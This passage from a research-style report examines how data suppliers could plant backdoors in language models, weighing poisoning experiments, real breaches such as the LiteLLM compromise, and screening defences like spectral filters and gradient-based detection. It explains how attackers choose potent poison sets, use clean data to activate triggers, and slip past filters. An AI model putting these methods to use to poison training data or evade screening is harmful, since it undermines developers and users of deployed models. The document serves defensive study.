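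The number also refers to documents that reach the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many web pages an attacker would have to try if they posted poison as public comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. About 72% of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. At these rates, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so getting 250 documents into the corpus would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Automated posting could probably manage that, but it is much more work than publishing 250 blog posts. A vendor under contract delivers data directly to the developer and avoids most of these losses.

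### A preference that follows the share

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with a different kind of poison. They had one model write short answers to everyday requests while secretly favouring a target, removed any answer that referred to the target, and trained another model on the rest. The second model still picked up the preference.

In one experiment the target was Catholicism, and the team varied the number of poisoned examples and the size of the dataset. They asked the trained model 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as potent as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of poisoned examples while keeping their share at 40% did not change the effect.

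This is much weaker evidence than 72 pretraining runs. It covers one target in one model, and the datasets differ in size by a factor of two, compared with a factor of a hundred in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Still, the pattern contradicts a general rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters.

Both results can hold if an attack's success depends on how much clean data counteracts the poison. This is an inference that neither team tested. No clean example in Alder's data mentions the Lindqvist guideline, so none teaches the model to respond to it safely. A general fondness for Catholicism, by contrast, isn't limited to a trigger. It presumably depends on habits of wording that the model uses in every answer, so each clean answer trains those habits back towards normal.

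Two toy calculations illustrate the difference. In the first, θ is the strength of a habit that poisoned examples pull towards 1 and clean ones pull towards 0. If p is the poison share, training minimises p(θ − 1)² + (1 − p)θ², which gives θ = p, so the strength depends only on the share. In the second, θ is the response to a trigger that only poisoned examples contain, and each of them closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. After k poisoned examples, θ = 1 − 0.99^k, which is about 0.92 for k = 250, regardless of the amount of clean data.

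Some other results fit this explanation. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse, with no trigger. They held the poison share fixed while the corpus grew twentyfold, so the amount of poison grew with it. The bias before fine-tuning stayed roughly stable across model sizes. If only the amount of poison mattered, the larger models should have been far more biased, unless the effect had already levelled off. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%, so for this payload the larger models were harder to influence.

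Rando and Tramèr's backdoor fits this pattern less well. It had a trigger, but it failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. This may be because preference training goes through a reward model, but that is a guess.

For an attacker who just wants to make a model worse overall, the share of poisoned data is the natural measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared poisoned and clean models on clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison share and C and a are constants fitted to the runs. They proved that a would normally be 2 if the training objective varied smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training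 time. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. Whatever the exponent, the damage shrinks towards zero as the share does, so a supplier of a few hundred documents could hardly make a large model worse overall.

### When clean data helps the attacker

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which clean data strengthens a backdoor, whereas in the results so far it has weakened the poison or made no difference. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, which cut the poison share from 100% to under 5%.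 A model newly trained on the combined lists answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training longer on the poison alone did not have the same effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can attribute the German to either, and it tends to pick the task. An ordinary chat doesn't involve the task, so nothing shows. Clean lists reveal that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. In their formula, the fraction of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger is

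L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 matching clean ones.

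However much clean data the developer adds, L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/nₚ). With these constants, the ceiling is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples, 25% for 500 and 3% for 50. The number of poisoned examples sets this ceiling, and the amount of clean data determines how close the attack gets to it. In the real experiment, with 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor started to work at about 500 poisoned ones. When the poisoned share was so low that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, extra clean data weakened the backdoor again, which the formula doesn't capture.

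The kind of clean data also mattered, because the German disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. It also disappeared in all nine settings where they removed the names, including some where the trigger had worked more than 90% of the time. Removing the names comes close to testing whether a trigger protects poison from dilution, but the researchers did not vary the number and share of poisoned examples separately in the version without names.

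The effect extends beyond hidden signals in lists of numbers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 600 answers that gave obsolete bird names to a user called Michael took on a nineteenth-century persona in 8% of its replies to him. Adding 20,000 answers that gave current bird names to other users raised this to 72%. The models were small, and nearly all the language-model experiments fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining. If it occurs in commercial fine-tuning, Alder could train a test model on Brook's delivery alone, see nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by mixing in clean data from another supplier.

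### Which examples the attacker picks

An attack's success depends on which examples are poisoned as well as how many. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with between two and nine poisoned examples. They changed only which requests carried the poison, keeping the trigger, payload, clean data and number of poisoned examples the same. The attack success rate, measured with one reply per prompt, ranged from 3% to 80%.

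Their method fine-tunes the model on a few hundred random sets of poisoned examples, trains a second, smaller model to predict which sets work, and uses it to rank hundreds of thousands of new sets. They then fine-tune the model on the most promising sets to test them. In one setting, four poisoned examples among 200 clean ones were meant to make the model refuse any request that began with a certain date. Random sets had an average success rate of 4%, compared with 72% for the selected set.

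The effect also depends on how the examples are combined. When the researchers built a set one example at a time, the best pair they found had no effect. Adding a third example brought the rate to 33%, and a fourth brought it to 76%. Four copies of the single best example had no effect. The better sets covered varied topics and often used open-ended requests. Draganov and colleagues also found that open-ended requests transmitted the hidden preference they studied better than narrower ones did.

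Such a search takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, too many for most individual annotators. But a vendor could search on a small scale, because predictions learned from short runs also identified effective sets for longer ones. Some sets also worked on models the search had never used. For two of the three payloads, they beat random sets on six of nine such models. A developer therefore can't treat 250 documents or 100 traces as a safe lower limit, because those numbers come from attacks that didn't choose their examples this way.

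Muhamed and colleagues also doubled the clean data while keeping the selected poison. When every update averaged over the whole dataset, the attack success rate dropped to 0%. With the usual small batches, it reached 71% in some runs. This fits the idea that poison has to make up much of some individual updates, which it can do in a small batch but not when clean data dilutes it in every update.

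### Larger models and harder payloads

Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents provide a rough check on the 250-document result. Their lowest dose in the main corpus was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish study. The gibberish attack worked reliably at its dose, whereas the 2,500 short documents in the agent experiment gave a 32-try success rate of only 1.4%. The comparison isn't clean, because Hu and colleagues tested their agent after full post-training, and because reproducing an exact command in the middle of a task is harder than producing gibberish.

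Neither the number nor the share predicts their other results well. They put 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger into each of three corpora of different sizes, one per model. After post-training, the 32-try rates were 0.6% for the smallest model (a share of 0.07%), 20.8% for the middle one (0.025%) and 0.8% for the largest (0.01%). Each figure comes from a single run, and results of this attack vary a great deal between runs, so the pattern may be noise.

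No published experiment has tested whether a fixed number of examples is enough to poison pretraining at the scale of a frontier model. The largest corpus in the gibberish study was 260 billion tokens, whereas developers train frontier models on more than 10 trillion. In a corpus of 10 trillion, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about four in every hundred million, roughly a fortieth of the lowest share at which the gibberish attack succeeded. Fine-tuning attacks have been tested on a larger model. Muhamed and colleagues planted the refusal backdoor in Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, using two selected examples among 200 clean ones, and it worked on 72% of single tries. But a real fine-tuning dataset would be thousands of times larger.

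The other gap in the evidence is complex payloads. Simple payloads include gibberish, a switch of language, a stock refusal and a fixed command, and a model can learn each of these as one simple response. Hu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that poisoned pretraining data can durably teach a model to write commands that adapt to the machine they run on, or to insert subtle flaws tailored to each codebase. Such payloads might need far more examples, and the number might then grow with the size of the corpus.

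## The case for doubt: what has happened outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a data supplier planting a backdoor in a deployed model. In *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026), the security company Semgrep wrote that there was "no public evidence" that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model, but warned that the industry has no reliable way to detect such tampering. Still, labs have bought outside data for years. If a hundred examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a sceptic can fairly ask why nobody has caught a supplier doing it.

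### Why the experiments may overstate the danger

In most of the experiments, researchers put the poison straight into the training set. A real developer filters its data, removes near-duplicates and often trains on only a sample of what remains. Suppose Alder notices that Brook's 100 Lindqvist pairs share much of their wording and keeps only 40 of them, then trains on a random quarter of the delivery. About ten of the pairs would be used in training. In the retail experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 100 were enough, so losses like these could defeat an attack. An attacker can send more examples and vary the wording, but has to guess how many will get through.

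The payloads were also simple. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers who planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents stressed that it is unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. One of them, Vasilios Mavroudis, told Fortune that he worried about a model that drops its safety training when it detects a certain sequence of words. The 250-document experiment did not test that, though the team did plant such a backdoor by fine-tuning on far smaller datasets.

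Developers may also remove a backdoor unknowingly, because they train their models heavily on good examples. *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, in the news digest Briefly, reports that 50 to 100 good examples greatly weakened a backdoor planted by 250 bad ones, and 2,000 almost eliminated it. But those examples taught the model to ignore the trigger, so writing them required knowing what it was, and Alder has no reason to write any safe answers about the Lindqvist guideline.

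Some published success rates favor the attacker by allowing many tries, such as the 32 in Hu and colleagues' measure. An attacker who expects only one chance at a valuable target would care about the lower single-try rate.

A vendor also has a lot to lose. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025, and its business depends on labs trusting its data. If a lab traced a planted backdoor to Mercor's management, the company would probably fail. This is a good reason to expect honesty from a vendor's owners, but less so from an intruder or a contractor like Cole, who would lose little if the vendor failed.

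### Intrusion: the Mercor breach

The closest known event to a supplier attack is the intrusion at Mercor in the spring of 2026. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the intrusion began when a group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner. The group used Trivy to obtain the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services.

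The group then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. The Next Web dates this to 27 March, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the project's own account, gives 24 March and says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched each machine for passwords, access keys, and credentials for cloud services and databases. It sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to the project.

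Mercor told its staff on 31 March that the incident had affected its systems "along with thousands of other organizations worldwide". According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), it was the first victim of TeamPCP's campaign to say so publicly. A group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The group published samples that appeared to include internal Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims, so the evidence for the amounts is largely the group's own account.

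Meta indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor after a data breach, according to a WIRED report republished as AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026). Contractors on Meta projects could no longer log hours. A manager on one of these projects told staff only that Mercor was "reassessing the project scope". OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. The labs' main worry was that stolen datasets would reveal their training methods to competitors.

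None of these accounts mentions altered training data, or any check for it. The entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*, also describes only exposed data. Yet the malware collected database and cloud credentials, which often let the holder change files as well as read them. An intruder with such access to Brook could have edited a delivery before Alder received it. The intruders probably copied data from Mercor, but nobody has shown publicly that they left it unchanged.

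LiteLLM was able to answer this question about its own software by checking every release from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. Its staff computed a digital fingerprint of each file and compared the contents with the saved history of the source code. A data vendor could run the same check only if it had kept a trustworthy copy of what it delivered.

Later intrusions suggest why thieves might not bother with poisoning. In October 2026 an attacker again put malware into LiteLLM, using a key that the company had exposed in May and failed to revoke. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that users downloaded the malicious package about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of uploading the package, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. Thieves can use stolen credentials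 immediately, whereas poisoned data takes months to reach a finished model and may never work. This supports the sceptic's view that poisoning is unattractive to attackers, though a government might be willing to wait.

The same month, hackers stole datasets and other AI-related data from Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). They had gained access to its development machines and run their own program there, so they could probably do more than read files. Greig does not mention altered data either.

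Mercor survived its breach. By July it was in early talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, and its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Labs would presumably punish a vendor much more harshly for deliberate sabotage than for weak security. But an intruder who poisons data through a vendor relies on weak security, which seems to do only modest damage to the vendor's business.

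### Protest and propaganda

Some people openly try to poison models as a protest. An online movement wants to make AI systems less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini to make*. The Register reported in January 2026 that one project, Poison Fountain, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to subtly faulty code. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how these efforts have affected a deployed model.

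The effect is probably small. General damage depends on the share of the corpus that is poisoned, and even a million pages of 1,000 tokens each would be only 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, before any filtering. Protesters who agreed on a single trigger might need far fewer pages, but they would have to recruit in public, where a developer could also read the instructions.

The Pravda network is a group of propaganda websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes more than three million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, so researchers suspect that they are meant for AI crawlers.

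Measurements of the network's effect on chatbots differ. In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and about 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly on topics that more reliable sources had hardly covered. The two teams asked different questions, which may explain much of the gap.

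Neither audit can show that a model learned the claims in training, because many chatbots search the web and can repeat a page they have just found. To find out, a researcher would have to turn off web search and compare the chatbot with a model trained without the network's pages. Graf and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they trained their own small models, but no outsider can do it for a commercial chatbot. The network's propaganda also isn't a backdoor, since it needs no trigger.

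### Demonstration: unsafe code for under $100

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for Semgrep, made an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) write vulnerable code. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She posted about the project on X, and *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account.

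Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned the model to write code in a different style, and it kept using that style even when she told it to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The model regularly reproduced the flaw, including on new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. She also reported that larger models were easier to change than smaller ones.

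Antipov does not report an attack success rate or the number of tries. He calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger, so the model may have learned to write unsafe code in general. He also does not mention any clean examples alongside the ten bad ones, so that number is hard to compare with the hundred or more that Boisvert and colleagues mixed into thousands of clean traces.

The attacker in the demonstration also had more control than a data supplier would. Paxton-Fear controlled the whole training run, like someone who downloads a model, alters it and passes it on, whereas a supplier controls only some of the examples. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that an altered model is a new file with a different digital fingerprint, so users who accept only the official release are safe from it. That defence does not work against a dishonest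 supplier. If Brook's poison is in Alder's training data, Alder's official release will contain the backdoor and its fingerprint will match.

Antipov also describes an earlier demonstration by David Kaplan, who leads AI security work at the company Origin. Kaplan built a model that stole data during drug-development tasks by sending it out through an email tool without telling the user. Both demonstrations show that harmful behavior can be built into a model's weights, but neither involved an outside supplier's data or a model that the public relied on.

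### Where vendors get their data

The data market makes it hard to tell who made what. Mercor and its competitors use codenames for their projects, and their chief executives rarely discuss the work in public, according to the WIRED report. Some companies also have financial ties to each other. Dina notes that Mercor's chief executive had personally invested in Deeptune before Mercor acquired it.

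*Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, by Куликова, describes a dispute over trade secrets rather than sabotage. The founders of two rival firms, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied that the company helps anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

Second-hand data lengthens the chain further. A vendor can buy the internal records of a company that has shut down, such as emails, chat logs, support tickets and code, which are attractive because they show how people do real office work. But the people who wrote them have moved on, and the records may have passed through a liquidator and a broker. If Brook had bought such an archive and turned it into coding tasks, a former employee, an intruder years earlier, the broker or someone at Brook could have added the Lindqvist guideline, and only Brook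 would appear on Alder's invoice.

### How much an empty record proves

The public will hear of a supplier's backdoor only if someone notices the behaviour, recognises it as sabotage rather than an ordinary fault, traces it to the supplier and publishes the finding. Each step can easily fail. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, and Semgrep adds that an attacker could aim a backdoor at one particular user. A lab that found a backdoor would have commercial reasons to deal with the supplier quietly.

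Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps has an even chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. One incident in 16 would then become public. With ten incidents, the chance that none had become public would be (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52%. With a hundred, it would be about 0.2%. On these assumptions, the absence of public incidents is good evidence against widespread sabotage by suppliers and almost no evidence against a handful of cases. Even the first conclusion requires incidents to come to light independently, and a hundred backdoors could all stay hidden if no lab is looking for them.

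The sceptic's conclusion should therefore depend on how likely a backdoor is to be exposed. Someone might think there is a 20% chance that one supplier backdoor exists and an 80% chance that none does. The lack of reports should lower the 20% to about 19% if only one in 16 such backdoors would have become public, but to about 5% if four in five would have.

The *flyingpenguin* post argues that detection is more feasible than Semgrep suggests, because anyone who has the weights can examine them. But the lack of recorded cases is informative only if people have looked, and outsiders can't examine the weights of a closed model. The sceptic's better argument is that attackers leave evidence when they use a backdoor. If Alder's assistant sent a customer's files to a strange server, the customer's security team might notice. That is a reason to doubt that anyone is using supplier backdoors on a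 large scale, but a dormant backdoor would leave no such evidence.

Labs could make the lack of known cases more informative by reporting searches that found nothing. A useful report would list the models examined and the number of planted test backdoors that the lab's staff caught. If they caught 45 out of 50 and found no others, readers could estimate a roughly 90% chance of detecting similar backdoors. After a breach, a vendor could say whether it had compared its deliveries with trusted copies, and incident databases could record theft and alteration separately. Labs that share a vendor could also exchange suspicions confidentially, since several may have received the same bad batch and each seen only one odd output.

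## The case for screening data before training

A developer has its best chance to stop poisoned data when a delivery arrives. At that point Brook's 50,000 pairs are still stored separately under Brook's name, and Alder has spent nothing on training with them. If Alder finds the 100 Lindqvist pairs then, it can reject the delivery, ask Brook who wrote them and check that person's other work. If it misses them, it has to recognise the behaviour they cause after training, trace it to its source and pay for another training run.

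*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aims to identify poisoned examples before training begins, so that a developer can train on the rest. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) argue similarly about data that weakens a model's safety by accident. If a small part of the data causes most of the damage, a developer can remove that part first. They work at DatologyAI, a data-curation company with a commercial interest in the idea. Concern about suppliers goes back at least to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), which lists dishonest data curators and crowd workers among the possible attackers.

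### What a random sample can find

Suppose a supplier delivers 260 million tokens in about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and 250 of them are poisoned, the number used to plant the gibberish backdoor. If Alder reads 1,000 randomly chosen documents, the chance that at least one is poisoned is 1 − (1 − 250/155,000)^1,000, or about 80%.

If Alder has already mixed the delivery into a corpus of 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents, a random sample of 1,000 documents has only about a 0.16% chance of containing a poisoned one. Alder would have to read a million documents to bring that chance back to 80%.

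This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of screening by supplier. If the corpus came from 1,000 suppliers of this size and Alder had no idea which to suspect, it would have to read 1,000 documents from each, again a million in total. Sampling by supplier saves work only if Alder can concentrate on a few suppliers, such as those that are new or have just had a break-in. The other benefit is that Alder knows at once who delivered any poisoned document it finds.

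A reviewer may also fail to recognise a poisoned document they have drawn. If they recognise half of the poisoned documents they read, the chance of finding at least one falls from 80% to about 55%, and if they recognise one in ten, it falls to 15%. A reader would probably notice several hundred random tokens, although scraped text contains plenty of harmless gibberish. Hu and colleagues' technical prose would be harder to spot. A reader might notice an odd phrase that appeared twice, but the chance of drawing two or more poisoned documents is only about 48%.

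### Rules, word counts and AI judges

Alder could have a program read everything instead. The simplest program applies rules, such as rejecting any answer whose code turns off certificate checks. That rule would find all 100 Lindqvist pairs, along with some legitimate examples of test code, but somebody has to think of the payload before they can write the rule.

A word-frequency test doesn't require this. It compares how often each phrase occurs in a delivery with how often it occurs elsewhere. "The Lindqvist guideline" appears in 100 of Brook's pairs and in none of the 450,000 from other sources, so it would rank high. But every product name and stock phrase that only Brook's contractors use would also rank high, and someone would have to review them all.

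ONION, a filter from 2021, deletes words that make a sentence much less predictable to a language model. It was designed to clean requests to a finished model, but a developer could apply the same test to training text. Zhao and colleagues tested it in experiments where the triggers were rare tokens, an inserted sentence, words in several places, or a Biblical writing style. With one answer counted per question, ONION cut the attack success rate of the rare tokens from 85% to 6% on one dataset, but only from 99% to 91% on another. It did almost nothing against the Biblical style, presumably because no single word is out of place. It also damaged ordinary questions, and on one dataset the share that the model answered correctly fell from 63% to 51%.

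An LLM judge is a language model used to flag suspicious examples. Draganov and colleagues used one in two stages. The judge first read up to 1,000 randomly chosen examples together, looked for a theme that suggested poisoning, and wrote instructions for telling poisoned examples from clean ones. It then applied those instructions to each example in turn, and the researchers deleted whatever it flagged. This design suits poison that makes up much of a dataset. A sample of 1,000 from Brook's delivery would contain about two Lindqvist pairs, too few to form a clear theme.

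*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports discouraging results from a test on poisoned crowdsourced data. A judge rated each instruction-answer pair for relevance, responsiveness, safety, privacy and respect for safeguards. The researchers also tried three anomaly detectors, which look for statistically unusual text, on the instructions, the answers and both together. Most of these set-ups found no poison.

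The best filter, an anomaly detector applied to the answers, had an F1 score of 0.378 and still missed most of the poison. F1 combines recall (the share of the poison that a filter catches) with precision (the share of flagged examples that are poison), and a perfect filter scores 1. The poisoned pairs were ordinary, relevant and apparently harmless, so a judge looking for bad content had no reason to flag them.

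A narrower question might work better. If Alder asked a strong current model whether each of Brook's answers contains a security flaw, the model would probably detect the missing certificate check, because the flaw is visible in the answer. A payload that is harmless in itself, such as a preference for one company's products, would give the model less evidence.

### Activation clustering

Another approach is to examine how a model represents an example internally. Most of the results date from 2018 to 2023 and come from small classifiers, so they are weak evidence about today's models, but newer filters build on the same ideas.

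Chen and colleagues trained a network on the suspect data, then ran every training example through it and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its answer. For each label, they compressed these numbers to ten dimensions and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to split the examples into two clusters. In one test, the poisoned images were stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled "speed limit". The network recognises real speed limit signs by their usual features and the poisoned images by the stop sign and the sticker, so the two kinds should end up in different clusters.

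However, k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the researchers needed a way to tell whether either cluster was poison. One clue was size. Clean data split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while poison usually formed a small cluster that matched the poison share. A more reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If most of the signs labelled as speed limits were classified as stop signs, the labels were false.

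When 10% to 33% of the examples with the target label were poisoned, this method separated poisoned from clean data almost perfectly in datasets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In the film reviews, the most characteristic word of the smaller cluster was the trigger, a made-up signature.

Later results were worse. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the clusters overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many sets of clean images scored as high as sets containing backdoor examples.

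### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each example a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. Let R(xᵢ) be the trained network's representation of example i, a list of numbers from one of its later layers, and let R̄ be the average over all examples with the same label. The developer subtracts R̄ from every representation to centre the data, then finds v, the direction in which the centred points vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that the points form. The score is the squared projection onto it:

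τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The developer deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains.

Suppose a dataset has four clean examples at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a poisoned one at (5, 0). Their average is (1, 0), and subtracting it gives (0, 0), (−2, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (4, 0). These points vary most along the horizontal axis, so v is (1, 0). The clean examples score 0, 4, 1 and 1, and the poisoned one scores 16.

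Tran and colleagues tested a filter for poisoned images on a dataset with 5,000 clean images for each of ten labels, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In their main results, the filter missed between 0 and 57 poisoned images. After retraining, the trigger worked at most about one percentage point more often than on a network trained only on clean images.

The filter deletes 1.5 times as many images as the developer thinks an attacker might have added. With an estimate of 250, it deletes 375 images per label, so even with a perfect ranking it would delete 125 clean images. The developer doesn't know which label the attacker chose, and applying the filter to all ten would delete at least 3,500 of the 50,000 clean images, or 7%.

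Tran and colleagues also proved that the scores separate the two groups if the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations is at least 6σ²/ε. Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the poison share. At a share of 5%, the required distance is about 11σ. At 0.2%, the share in Brook's delivery, it is about 55σ. The method may still work when the groups are closer, but rare poison is difficult to find because a few examples barely affect the direction in which the whole dataset varies most.

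Poison can also go undetected when the clean data varies a lot in some other direction. If two of the clean points in the tiny case move from (0, 1) and (0, −1) to (0, 10) and (0, −10), the data varies most along the vertical axis. The poisoned example then scores 0, while those two clean points score 100 each.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by rescaling the data. The method keeps only the main directions of variation, then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples alone. (The covariance records how widely the data spreads in each direction and how the directions vary together.) The method then uses these estimates to whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that clean examples vary equally in all directions. In the modified tiny case, the four clean points have a variance of 0.5 horizontally and 50 vertically. Dividing each coordinate by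 the square root of its variance puts every clean point 1.4 units from the centre and the poisoned one 7.1 units away, so the poisoned point stands out again.

Because nobody knows in advance which examples are clean, Hayase and colleagues use robust estimators, which give roughly the right answer even if a small share of the data is corrupt. They then score the examples with a formula that emphasises the directions with the most remaining variation.

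With a one-pixel trigger and 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, both SPECTRE and the original spectral filter removed the backdoor. With 125 poisoned images, the trigger worked on 63% of test images without a defence. It worked on 83% after the original filter, because the filter had deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones, and on none after SPECTRE. SPECTRE was less dependable in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), where it detected a different attack on images of house numbers, but its accuracy on another dataset never exceeded 50%.

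These methods are hard to apply to a modern assistant. They sort examples by label first, and an open-ended answer has no label. Text may also need more than one direction. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that the top singular vector was not always enough for code, and combined the top ten. The methods also need a network already trained on the suspect data, so screening can come before the final training run, but only after an earlier one. This is practical with a small test model, though a small model may not represent the poison as a large one would.

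### Gradient filters

Recent filters for language models calculate an example's gradient, or how training on it would change the model, without a trial training run. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) presents GraCeFul, which groups examples with similar gradients into clusters. GradSentry builds on GraCeFul but scores each example separately.

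GradSentry takes the gradient for the model's output layer, which converts internal features into a score for every possible next token. This gradient is a huge matrix, so the method keeps only an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns. It then finds the 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in each of 16 independent directions. Dividing each by their total gives proportions p₁ to p₁₆, and the score is their entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

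H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score high because they have to teach both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. On a graph of the scores, clean and poisoned examples should form two peaks, and the method puts its threshold in the valley between them. If there is no clear valley, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

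The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets of 3,400 to 5,000 examples each, with a 10% poison share and the four kinds of trigger described above. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. It also caught all the poison at shares from 1% to 90%. When the datasets contained no poison, it wrongly flagged 0.06% of examples in two of them, 0.6% in a third and 10.6% in the fourth. GraCeFul flagged 48% of the fourth.

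GradSentry took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. At that speed, Alder could screen Brook's 50,000 pairs in less than an hour, or somewhat longer if the code is much longer than the test answers. The lowest share of poison tested was 1%, five times Brook's 0.2%, but this may not matter much because each score depends only on the example itself. But with so little poison, the second peak might be too small to detect, in which case the method would use the fixed threshold.

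A bigger doubt is that GradSentry may have partly been detecting the length of the poisoned answers. In all these tests, the poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link, while clean answers to factual questions are often just a few words. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token that the model learns to predict, so a one-token answer can produce only one direction, and a longer answer can produce many. If this guess is right, GradSentry would do worse on Brook's delivery, where safe and unsafe code are about the same length. A researcher could test the guess by making the clean answers as long as the poisoned ones.

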